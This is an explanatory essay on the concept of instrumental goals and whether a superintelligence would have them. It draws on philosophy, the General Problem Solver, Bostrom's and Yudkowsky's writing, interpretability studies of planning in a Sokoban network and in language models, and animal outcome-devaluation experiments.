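# What an instrumental goal is for a superintelligence that does not think as humans do

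## What is an instrumental goal, and which parts of the idea come from human thinking?

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to bring about something else. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about outcomes, such as a person, an animal, a firm, or perhaps a computer program. A final goal, which many writers call a terminal goal, is something the agent pursues for its own sake. For someone saving for a house, the savings are an instrumental goal. They serve a final goal, or something closer to one, which might be comfort, security, or a garden.

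Researchers who worry about advanced AI rely heavily on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. Nobody knows what final goals it would have, but several researchers argue that we can predict some of its instrumental goals. They base this on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. That prediction only makes sense if a superintelligence would have instrumental goals, and our ordinary notion of an instrumental goal comes from people, who want something, work out how to get it and take the first step.

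### A chain of errands

Arbital's *Instrumental*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, defines an instrumental goal as an event that an agent tries to bring about in order to bring about some other goal. For example, if you want to drink milk and need to drive to the shop for it, you first need to open the car door and get in. Opening the door and being in the car are instrumental goals. The entry uses "subgoal" as a synonym, but it is more helpful here to reserve that word for an intermediate outcome that a planner explicitly represents and works towards. Every subgoal is then an instrumental goal, but whether there are other kinds of instrumental goal is an open question.

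An instrumental goal matters only because of the goal it serves. Someone who opens a car door to drive to the shop for milk no longer has a reason to do either if a neighbour brings some over. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a well-functioning mind as one that keeps instrumental goals only as long as they are useful. Its example is a robot that fetches coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to step out of the way of a truck, because it can't deliver coffee if it is crushed. If sacrificing itself were somehow the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might do so more readily than a person would. People seldom separate means from ends this completely. They mostly value their own survival for its own sake as well as for what it lets them do, and they often come to value other means in the same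 way after pursuing them for years.

A chain can also go wrong when an agent works on one link and forgets the rest. In an example from the philosopher Ryan Millsap, Kenny has to bake a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would achieve the goal of baking a loaf, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. Kenny's full instrumental goal was therefore to bake a loaf and leave enough flour for the cake. People add such conditions without noticing, because they keep the end in mind while they work on the means.

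### What philosophers mean by means-end reasoning

Millsap's example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), which describes its subject as adopting suitable means to one's ends. This involves means-end reasoning, which is choosing an action because one expects it to lead to a wanted outcome.

Philosophers count several kinds of action as means to an end. An action can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the room to light up. It can be part of the end rather than a cause of it, as playing one measure is part of performing a sonata. It can meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it. In the car door example, opening the door also meets a precondition, since it does not itself provide any milk. An action can also prevent something that might get in the way, as vaccination prevents an illness that might have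 kept a child from finishing the school year. An action with only some chance of helping can still count as a means.

Philosophers usually explain what instrumental reasoning requires of a person by describing how it fails. A person is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. When human instrumental reasoning succeeds, the person represents an end (she has it in mind as something to achieve), believes that the means leads to it, and adopts the means because of that belief.

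An agent can pursue something as a means because it falsely believes that doing so will serve its end. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. She sets out to mix the bottle's contents with tonic, although this won't give her the drink she wants. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind her, finding it would help, but it isn't one of her goals because she doesn't know the gin is there. What would help an agent therefore differs from what the agent pursues because it expects it to help. The two overlap so much in a competent person that people can use one word for both.

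The word "because" in the third ingredient excludes side effects, which are outcomes that an action causes but that played no part in why the agent chose it. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain, so the pain is naturally described as a side effect. An observer who saw only that pain reliably accompanied her work could not tell whether it was a means or a side effect. A person may also not yet be trying to bring about many of the outcomes on the path to her end. A new doctoral student knows that she will one day have to submit the final paperwork, but she can reasonably trust herself to form that intention when the day comes.

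An older puzzle is how an end and a belief about the means to it produce action at all. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion, however many extra premises Achilles supplies. Philosophers have constructed a practical counterpart, in which someone has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary, but does not take it. Giving her the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires does not help, because she will fail to act on that one too. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, is that the commitment to taking means is a disposition or capacity that she exercises on the ends she has. If so, a complete list of everything an agent wants and believes would leave out this third ingredient, which lies in how the items on the list act on one another. Some philosophers go further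 and suggest that a tendency to take the means is part of what makes a state an intention, in which case nothing could have an end without some tendency to take the means to it.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon turned this pattern into a computer program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Its first version dates from 1957, and they presented it in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). Its method became known as means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the desired one, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that tends to remove differences of that kind. If the operation will not work yet, making it work becomes a new goal. In the milk example, the difference is distance, driving removes distance, and driving requires a driver in the car.

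The detail is in Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, a manual for people who had to work on the code. GPS has three types of goal: to transform one expression into another, to reduce a difference between them, and to apply an operation. Pursuing one type sets up goals of the others, and the result is a tree with the original problem at the top. One of the manual's worked problems comes from symbolic logic. In words, the task is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". Three rewritings are enough:

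1. Swap the two halves, so that R stands last.
2. Replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q", which means the same in logic.
3. Swap P and Q.

Nobody wants the half-finished expressions for themselves. They matter only because the next rewriting starts from them.

In GPS, each instrumental goal is an identifiable structure that takes up about 100 to 150 words of computer memory. One cell holds the name of the goal the program is working on, and depending on how the work goes, the program moves down to a newly created subgoal or back up to the goal above. A programmer can print the tree of goals and see what each step is for. All three human ingredients have mechanical counterparts. The target expression serves as the represented end, and a table connecting kinds of difference with operations serves as the belief that a means leads to an end. The program then sets up a subgoal because of what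 it finds in that table.

GPS was deliberately designed to resemble human thinking. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell described the strategy behind this line of work. Researchers were to build programs from processes that resemble human ones, leaving out anything that people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic. They were then to collect detailed data on people solving the same problems, compare it with the program's behavior, and revise the program to reduce the differences. Much of that data consisted of people's own reports, recorded while they thought aloud. GPS shows that explicit subgoals are enough to solve certain problems. It is poor evidence that problem solving requires them, because its makers were looking for a program that worked the way people say they work.

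Simon and Newell also explained why people might work that way. The human mind does one thing at a time, and its elementary steps take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and storing a single new one for the long term takes five or ten seconds. Anyone with these limits has to be very selective about what to try. A system without them, they wrote, "might seek problem solutions in quite different ways". But the Logic Theorist, a forerunner of GPS that proved theorems in logic, was also selective. It typically explored a tree of about fifty branches for its harder proofs, when the number of possibilities had hundreds or thousands of digits. No computer could check that many, so some selectivity is surely not peculiar to humans, though pursuing one remembered subgoal at a time may well be.

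However, Simon and Newell argued in the same article that, to the extent that a system is adaptive, the demands of the task determine its behaviour, and its internal make-up shows only when the task pushes it to its limits. If that is right, any good enough problem solver, however it is built, would have to pass through the intermediate states that the problem imposes. For example, any system that takes the car to get milk would have to open the car door. It is still uncertain whether passing through such a state is enough to make it a goal.

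### Bostrom's version

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea the form in which most people now meet it in discussions of AI risk. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is deliberately narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. That exception may be irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and so highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition, which doesn't depend on what the planning is for.

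Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at means-end reasoning suits his purpose, which is to work out what different kinds of system would do. But it means that a superintelligence has instrumental goals by definition. If superintelligence is instead defined by what the system can achieve, as above, then whether the system uses means-end reasoning to achieve it is an open question. Bostrom does not hold to his definition rigidly, since he allows that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain.

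In two pioneering papers from 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would exhibit "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a felt urge, like a human's, that willpower can sometimes resist. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. Yet one would not normally say that a typical person has a drive to do it.

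The example removes the felt urge, but it is still a model case of means-end reasoning. The person filling out the forms knows what she wants to avoid, believes that filing will avoid it, and files for that reason. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, which mentions neither beliefs nor reasons. So "drive", the word Bostrom rejects, is the more human term, but Omohundro's definition of it requires less of a human mind than Bostrom's account does.

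Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom writes that it might be possible to build a system of arbitrarily high intelligence whose constitution is so alien that nothing in it clearly plays the part that beliefs and desires play in us. He suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral name. He makes this remark only to show that his argument does not depend on David Hume's view that belief cannot move anyone to act without desire, and he does not develop the idea. He still speaks of giving the system a final goal, but he does not explain what it would mean for the system to pursue one thing for the sake of another without beliefs and desires as we know them.

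### Five ways in which a superintelligence could differ from us

Even a less strange mind could make the ordinary concept hard to apply. It could differ from a human mind in at least five ways, and it could have one of these differences without the others.

1. It could search far more widely than we do. Bostrom expects plans that would not readily occur to us, some of them perhaps relying on physics that nobody has yet discovered. Would a mind with that reach still break a problem into subgoals?

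2. It could have no explicit subgoals. A system can act on a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it may meet, without containing anything like the goal tree that a programmer could print out from GPS. Can an outcome be an instrumental goal of a system that nowhere represents it as one?

3. It could use other concepts. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories in which it describes the world, and Bostrom notes that an agent whose ontology changes may have to restate its goals in the new terms. Would "survival" or "resources" pick out anything that such a mind pursues?

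4. It might not be one bounded individual. Software can copy itself, exchange memories and download skills, and Bostrom imagines a population of such agents as something closer to a "functional soup" than to a society of persons. He suggests that for some purposes we might tell its processes apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", and ignore bodies and memories. When some part of the soup does one thing for the sake of another, whose instrumental goal is it?

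5. It could have no stable final goals. Bostrom describes agents that rewrite their own, for instance to make a promise credible to others, or to save the cost of storing a preference that will almost never matter. People drift too: someone who decides to have a child may not yet value the child for its own sake, and may know that this will change. If what an agent pursues for its own sake keeps shifting, what are its instrumental goals instrumental to?

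## Would a far more capable mind still break problems into subgoals?

People use subgoals because they can't compare every possible course of action from start to finish. They make a separate goal of getting into the car, for example, because they can't think through the whole trip to the shop at once. A superintelligence might be able to plan that trip all at once, and a mind that could foresee the results of every possible course of action would have no use for subgoals. But no real mind can compare every course of action, and extra computing power increases how far ahead a planner can look by less than one might expect.

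### A decision rule with no subgoals in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described such a mind in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). His ideal decision-maker needs a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. It also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. It then scores every action by its expected utility:

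EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The sum runs over all outcomes, where U(O) is the utility of outcome O and P(O | A) is its probability given action A. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, and she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. Giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so he gives it to her.

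The utility function represents final goals here, but nothing in the formula represents instrumental goals, which Yudkowsky says have "vanished entirely". We would ordinarily say that the man wants to give his sister penicillin as a means of saving her. In the formula, giving her penicillin is just the action with the highest score. An action can also cover a long chain of events, such as throwing a rock that flies through the air and knocks an apple off a branch. The formula links the throw directly to the apple on the ground, without including the rock's flight.

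Yudkowsky says this formula is an inefficient way to make decisions. If each "action" is a sequence of acts, the number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, just as the number of sentences one could type grows with the number of letters allowed. A human planner sees that shooting herself in the foot is a bad first move and ignores every plan that starts with it. The formula doesn't represent the first step these plans share, so it has to score each plan separately.

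Instrumental goals come back once the planner represents how events lead to other events. If a state B tends to lead to C however B comes about, an agent that wants C can choose B first and then look for a way to reach it. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and he thinks an agent should discard it wherever the regularity fails. Getting into a car usually leads to driving it, but not if you get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. A sensible planner notices the exception and works out the full consequences instead.

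On this account, a superintelligence would have subgoals if it needed the aid.

### What a midpoint saves

If a planner has ten options at every step and a problem takes six steps to solve, there are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible sequences. But if the planner knows a good midpoint, a situation that it can reach in three steps and from which the goal is three steps away, it can search for each half of the plan separately. Each half has 10³, or 1,000, possible sequences, so it has to search only 2,000 in total.

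The saving grows very quickly with the length of the plan:

| Length of plan | Sequences with no subgoals | With one midpoint | With a subgoal every three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 1 million | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 12 steps | 1 trillion | 2 million | 4,000 |
| 24 steps | 1 trillion trillion | 2 trillion | 8,000 |

A planner that can check a million sequences can therefore solve six-step problems without any subgoals. Making it a thousand times faster only extends this to nine steps. With one midpoint, the same speedup takes it from about 12 steps to about 18. Greater speed raises the length at which subgoals start to help, but there are always longer plans. A plan of 100 steps has more possible sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe, and running a company or designing a drug takes far more than 100 steps.

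The example assumes that the planner knows a good midpoint. If it has to guess, it may try 2,000 sequences for each wrong guess, and after 500 wrong guesses at the six-step problem it would have done better to search without subgoals. Longer problems allow more wrong guesses, up to 500,000 at 12 steps. But some problems have no recognisable midpoint. A good combination lock gives no sign that the first three digits are right, so someone trying the combinations gains nothing by making those digits a subgoal, however clever she is.

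A more capable mind could also be a better judge of which options deserve attention. If it saw immediately that only two of the ten options at each step were worth considering, it would have to check only 4,096 sequences for a 12-step plan. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) gives a small example of how a better method can shorten a search without using subgoals. Breadth-first search, which explores outwards in all directions, visited 49 squares of a grid before it found the goal. A\* search, which favours squares that look closer to the goal, visited 28.

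But judgment of this kind reaches the same limit on longer plans. With two options at each step, there are more than a trillion possible 40-step sequences. A mind could avoid searching altogether only if it could always see the single best option. It would then have no use for subgoals in a plan of any length, though it might still act as if it had them. It is hard to believe that any physical system could do this for every problem, though most adults can do it in noughts and crosses.

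A stronger mind would probably use fewer subgoals than we do, and different ones. An experienced driver may plan her route and where to park, but she opens the car door without setting that as a goal. A superintelligence might treat building a factory the same way, as one familiar step among many. Each of its subgoals would then cover much more work than one of ours, and we might not recognise where it divides a problem.

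### How people choose their subgoals

If minds use subgoals because thinking takes effort, people should choose the subgoals that save them the most thought. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) modeled and tested this idea in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. In their example, someone has to walk from work to the post office, a trip she rarely makes. She could plan the whole route from scratch, or head for the café she visits every morning, because she can easily work out the way from there. Going by the café may make the walk longer, but it takes less planning.

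In their model, the value of heading for a subgoal is the expected value of R − t, where R is the reward for the resulting plan and t is the planning time. R is higher when the route has fewer steps. The planner chooses the chain of subgoals with the highest total value. The best set of subgoals to choose from is the one that gives the highest average value over all the trips the planner might need to make.

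If we remove t from the model, so that thinking uses no resources, subgoals lose their purpose. The planner can find the shortest route directly, and adding a stop along the way can't shorten it. In this respect, the model matches Yudkowsky's view of what subgoals are for.

It also shows that the usefulness of subgoals depends on how the planner searches. On a simple grid, adding a midpoint as a subgoal reduced the computation needed for breadth-first search and for iterative deepening, which looks one step ahead, then two, then three, and so on. But it increased the computation needed by a planner that moves at random, because such a planner will often reach the goal without passing through the midpoint. So one mind can have good reason to divide a problem differently from another, or not to divide it at all.

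Correa and colleagues then studied 806 people, each of whom learned to find their way around one of 30 maps sampled from the 11,117 possible ways of connecting eight locations. After dozens of trips, participants had to say which location they would visit on the way from one place to another, and which they would set as a subgoal. Among the theories of how a person ought to divide a task, the one based on the computation that planning requires, with iterative deepening as the search method, best predicted their answers. A simple rule of thumb, which picks the locations that the largest number of shortest routes pass through, predicted them even better. Because its predictions are close to that theory's and take far less computation, the researchers suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut.

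This is decent evidence about which subgoals people choose, but weaker evidence about how much they rely on them. The answers are self-reports, and during the trips participants saw a message saying that setting subgoals might be helpful. The researchers also compared the answers with the routes participants had taken where several routes were equally short. The routes fitted the subgoals people later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among the shortest routes at random. The difference is real but small, though people who more often declined to name a subgoal did tend to take longer routes.

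### Subgoals that have to leave room for each other

The arithmetic of midpoints also assumes that the two halves of a problem are independent. This is true of the maps, where your location fully describes your situation and it doesn't matter how you got there. In ordinary life, a subgoal describes only part of a situation. "Be at the café" leaves out how much time and money you have left. If you take a taxi there and can no longer afford the postage, you have reached the midpoint but can't complete the rest of the plan.

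Kenny's giant loaf, which would leave no flour for the cake, is the same kind of mistake. A planner could avoid such mistakes by checking every way of doing the first half against every way of doing the second, but in the six-step example it would then be back to checking 1,000 × 1,000 sequences. Adding a condition to the subgoal, as Kenny has to, takes less computation.

Some alignment researchers think subgoals differ in kind from final goals because a subgoal comes with an implicit requirement not to interfere with the rest of the plan. A final goal has no such requirement, so an agent that cared only about having the largest possible loaf would have no reason to save any flour.

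They are right about how a good planner treats its subgoals, but leaving room for other goals doesn't distinguish subgoals from final goals. Someone who values bread and cake equally for their own sake would also save some flour when making one so they could make the other. The milk example shows a clearer difference, which is that an agent can drop a subgoal once it is no longer needed for its end. The restraint also covers only the agent's own plans, so Kenny's subgoal gives him a reason to leave flour for his own cake but not for anyone else's.

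### Search that can take any goal

When a planner divides a problem into pieces, each piece is itself a planning problem. A single procedure that could take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it would therefore help. Researchers call this general-purpose search. A route finder is a narrow example. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento and Portland, and it can use the same procedure for each destination.

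People seem to have a general ability to solve problems, since a person can usually work out how to do a job she has never done before. She works on one part of the problem at a time instead of listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. When planning a trip to the grocery shop, she may first find a free hour and then pick a shop near where she will be, without yet thinking about the exact route or the space in the car boot.

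One way to find shortcuts like this is to ignore some of the constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful first guess at how far you have to go. The same method works for almost any two points in the maze. Such shortcuts generally depend much more on the planner's surroundings than on its goal. A person who is short of time does well to start with her calendar, whether she is arranging a meeting or a holiday.

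Another argument is that training would produce general-purpose search in an AI system. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. A compact solution requires particular values for fewer parameters, so more settings of the network will implement it, and training is more likely to find one. A single procedure that the network can reuse on every subproblem is more compact than separate machinery for each. If this is right, a powerful system that has learned to do many different things will probably contain a component that takes subgoals as input. These subgoals would be about as explicit as those in GPS, the problem-solving program of Newell, Shaw and Simon.

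However, the argument has gaps. A system that only ever pursued one goal might learn machinery suited to that goal alone, although even a single goal can involve many different subproblems. Speed also matters, as well as compactness. A network with plenty of storage capacity but little time to compute might do better to store its answers than to work them out again.

The definition is a problem too, because it covers only the procedure's inputs and outputs. A formula that solves every equation of a certain type in one step would seem to fit, provided the range of equations is wide enough, but it uses no subgoals. Solving many kinds of problem therefore doesn't prove that a system breaks them into subgoals, and researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it does.

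### Planning inside a network that plays Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the level impossible to solve, so it helps to plan ahead. The network learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game or planning procedure.

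To test whether the network had learned to plan anyway, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. These probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, which suggests that they were reading predictions already present in the network rather than computing them.

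Together, the predictions form a map of arrows that mostly connect boxes to targets. As these maps developed, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out not to work. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the maps predicted its later actions more accurately.

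The network might have these maps without using them to choose its moves. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to make it take the long one. They gave squares on the short route the pattern for "never" and the start of the long route the pattern for the correct direction. When they altered the player's route in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they used random patterns. For a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

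A box on a particular square is an intermediate outcome that the network represents in advance, and changing the representation changes what the network does. That comes close to a subgoal in the strict sense. The routes that grow backwards from the targets are especially suggestive, because each step in such a route seems to be there because of where it leads. As far as anyone has found, the network has no record like the one in GPS of what each step is for. The researchers had to infer that from how the arrows joined up.

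A useful test would be to remove a target halfway through and see whether the arrows leading to it disappear, since a means should be dropped once its end is gone. Bush and colleagues tried something similar, using levels in which walls appear and disappear, and they give examples of the network changing its plans in response.

They also studied an unusually convenient network. Its internal layers have the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square, and they could guess which concepts a Sokoban player would need. They report evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

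### A language model that picks its rhyme early

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the end of the second line and then looking for a word that rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, often does something else.

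Researchers built an approximate copy of a language model from 30 million "features", components that often respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

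The researchers then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. The model therefore seems to have chosen "rabbit" to complete the rhyme, and written "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit".

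An intermediate step inside a network counts as a subgoal only if it represents an outcome that later steps are directed towards. When the same model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The Texas features helped the model work out the answer, but they did not represent an outcome it was trying to bring about.

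Even a model trained on human writing can split a problem into parts that people don't use, and work on them at the same time. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92 while another worked out that the last digit was 5. The model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

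Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some of these features or the model sometimes improvises. They also say their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

Researchers have since tried to define planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future token early and that representation influences all the tokens leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into forward planning, in which the model forms an early representation of a future word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

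*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of language models, finds less support for the second stage. In the larger models (8 billion to 14 billion parameters), altering the rhyme features changed both the rhyme and the wording before it. The paper nevertheless concludes that these models plan forward but not backward. It also warns that its success rate is too high, because the researchers altered only couplets that the model had already rhymed.

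This disagreement matters for instrumental goals. If a model settled on "rabbit" early but that choice didn't affect the words leading up to it, the model would have an end without taking any means to it. The words "like a" would be a means to "rabbit" only if the model planned backward from it.

Finding a representation is also easier than interpreting it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a place in the network "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from other places. The cautious term is appropriate because a network may hold information that it never uses. A probe may also do the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to read ten moves at once from a model that navigates grids, both before and after the model reasons about the problem. It uses a decoder designed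 to do as little planning as possible, because otherwise the results might show only that the decoder could solve the grid.

If models needed subgoals less as they became more capable, we might expect larger models to plan less. In the Qwen-3 couplets, the larger models are the ones that plan, which is slight evidence against this idea. But the second line of a couplet is only about ten words long, so we may learn little from it about how a far more capable system would handle a plan with thousands of steps.

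## Can a system have instrumental goals that it does not represent?

Researchers can point to something close to a subgoal inside the Sokoban network. But a system can also seem to be working towards an intermediate outcome that nothing inside it represents. In a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on harassing the queen. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

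### Describing a program as if it had a goal

An as-if goal is a goal that describes and predicts a system's behaviour, whether or not the system represents it. Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this view, a chess program wants to get its queen out if you do better against it by assuming that it does.

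One objection is that a goal the system does not represent may be only the observer's shorthand. You could predict a river's course fairly well by saying that it wants to reach the sea, but you wouldn't learn what moves the water. The objection is more serious for instrumental goals than for goals in general, because calling a goal instrumental adds a claim about why the system pursues it. "The program gets its queen out in order to win" and "the program gets its queen out, and it also tries to win" predict the same moves in an ordinary game, so a record of the moves may not show whether the program gets its queen out because that helps it win.

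*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways such a program could work. It might contain an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game. The program would then follow this rule without representing it, much as a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, stretch". In that case, only the programmer believes that the queen should come out early.

Or the programmer might have been trying to keep the queen from coming out early. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first, and considers more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If the programmer designed its scoring for the middle and end of the game, when aggression matters more, few early moves will score well enough. The program will keep rejecting the moves of its less valuable pieces and will consider the queen much too early.

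Whether a chess program brings its queen out early could even depend on the opponent. If the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents may attack its knights, and it then has to bring out the queen to protect them. Cummins thinks it is misleading to say that this program wants its queen out. Intuitively, the goal is in the environment and belongs to the opponent.

The same complaint applies to all these programs, but they differ in whether the early queen is a means to anything. The programmer who wrote the instruction presumably saw it as a means to winning, so any means-end reasoning was hers. In the program with badly designed scoring, the early queen is a side effect. In the program with poor tactics, each queen move is a means to saving a knight, but getting the queen out early isn't a means to anything. Some of these differences would show against an opponent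 who left the knights alone. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home, but the program with the instruction would still bring it out.

### The key and the door

A smaller example makes it easier to see what is missing. Suppose a robot has to take a key, open a door with it and collect a reward of 10. Each of these takes one step. The robot discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward that is one step away counts for 90% of what it would be worth now. The value of a situation is the discounted reward that the robot can get from there:

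| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| Door open | 10 |
| Key in hand | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| No key | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

A robot that always moves to the most valuable situation within reach will take the key, because doing so raises the value of its situation from 8.1 to 9. That rise is the only sign that the key is a means to something else. The value 9 does not encode that the key is for opening the door, or that the door is for reaching the reward.

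The trace is also ambiguous. Another robot could care only about holding the key and get a reward of 0.9 for every step that it does so, forever. With the same discounting, having the key is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, and not having it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. These are the same values as in the table, but for this robot the key is a final goal. If the original robot didn't discount, every situation would be worth 10 and the rise would disappear, although the robot would need the key just as much.

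A robot can also arrive at the values in the table in very different ways. A planning robot has a model of its surroundings, so it can predict that taking the key will let it open the door and reach the reward behind it. It works backwards from the reward to calculate what each situation is worth.

A habit robot has no model. It starts with a value of zero for every situation and acts at random. Whenever it leaves a situation, it resets that situation's value to the reward it has just collected plus 0.9 times the stored value of the situation it has reached. The first time it finds the reward, the open door gets a value of 10. On the next successful run, having the key gets a value of 9, and on the one after that, not having the key gets a value of 8.1. From then on, it repeats what led to reward before. It ends up with the same values and behaviour as the planning robot.

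People can be like either robot. Cummins compares a novice and an expert who repair appliances. The novice knows that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in, and infers that he should check the plug. When an appliance won't start, the expert checks the plug without having to work out what to do, so she is faster than the novice and will make different kinds of mistakes. Only the novice sets himself the subgoal of checking the plug.

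### Systems that repeat what worked

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* calls a system like the planning robot a consequentialist because it selects actions by predicting their consequences. This use of the word is unrelated to the moral theory of consequentialism. A pseudoconsequentialist behaves in some ways as if it selected actions this way, but it has no explicit model and makes no explicit forecasts.

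Natural selection has no mind and foresees nothing, yet it produces behavior that serves a goal. Spiders weave webs because the webs of earlier spiders caught prey, and those spiders left descendants. Saying that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey is a fair approximation. Similarly, a program that has learned to play the video game Pong may not represent what would happen if it moved the paddle somewhere else, and may only be repeating what won before. A rat that knows a maze may be repeating a series of turns that previously led it to food.

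In each case, past consequences stand in for future ones. This works only as long as the environment stays the same. When people started to use birth control, sex led to children less reliably, but people kept the desires that had led to children in the past. If someone moves the food, the rat in the maze will run to where the food used to be.

However, changing the environment doesn't always distinguish the two kinds of system. If someone changes the lock overnight, the planning robot will also take the useless key because its model is out of date, just as the woman mixed petrol with tonic because she thought the petrol was gin. To distinguish planning from habit, we have to let the system learn of the change without letting it try its old behaviour and see it fail. Psychologists who study animals have an experiment that does this.

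### Outcome devaluation

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson published an influential version of the experiment in 1981. It is known as outcome devaluation, and an early form of it, which *Investigating habits* describes, has three stages:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters give the rats the same food together with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, until the rats develop an aversion to the food.
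3. The rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces any food.

The last stage has to be run without food. If pressing still produced food, a rat might press out of habit, taste the food and gradually learn to stop. Without food, a rat that presses less from the start must be combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

Rats with a moderate amount of training pressed less once the food was devalued, but rats that Adams had trained for much longer kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists therefore distinguish goal-directed actions, which change when the value of the outcome changes, from habits, which don't. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* adds that an animal apparently has a representation of the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action,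 but not when it acts from habit.

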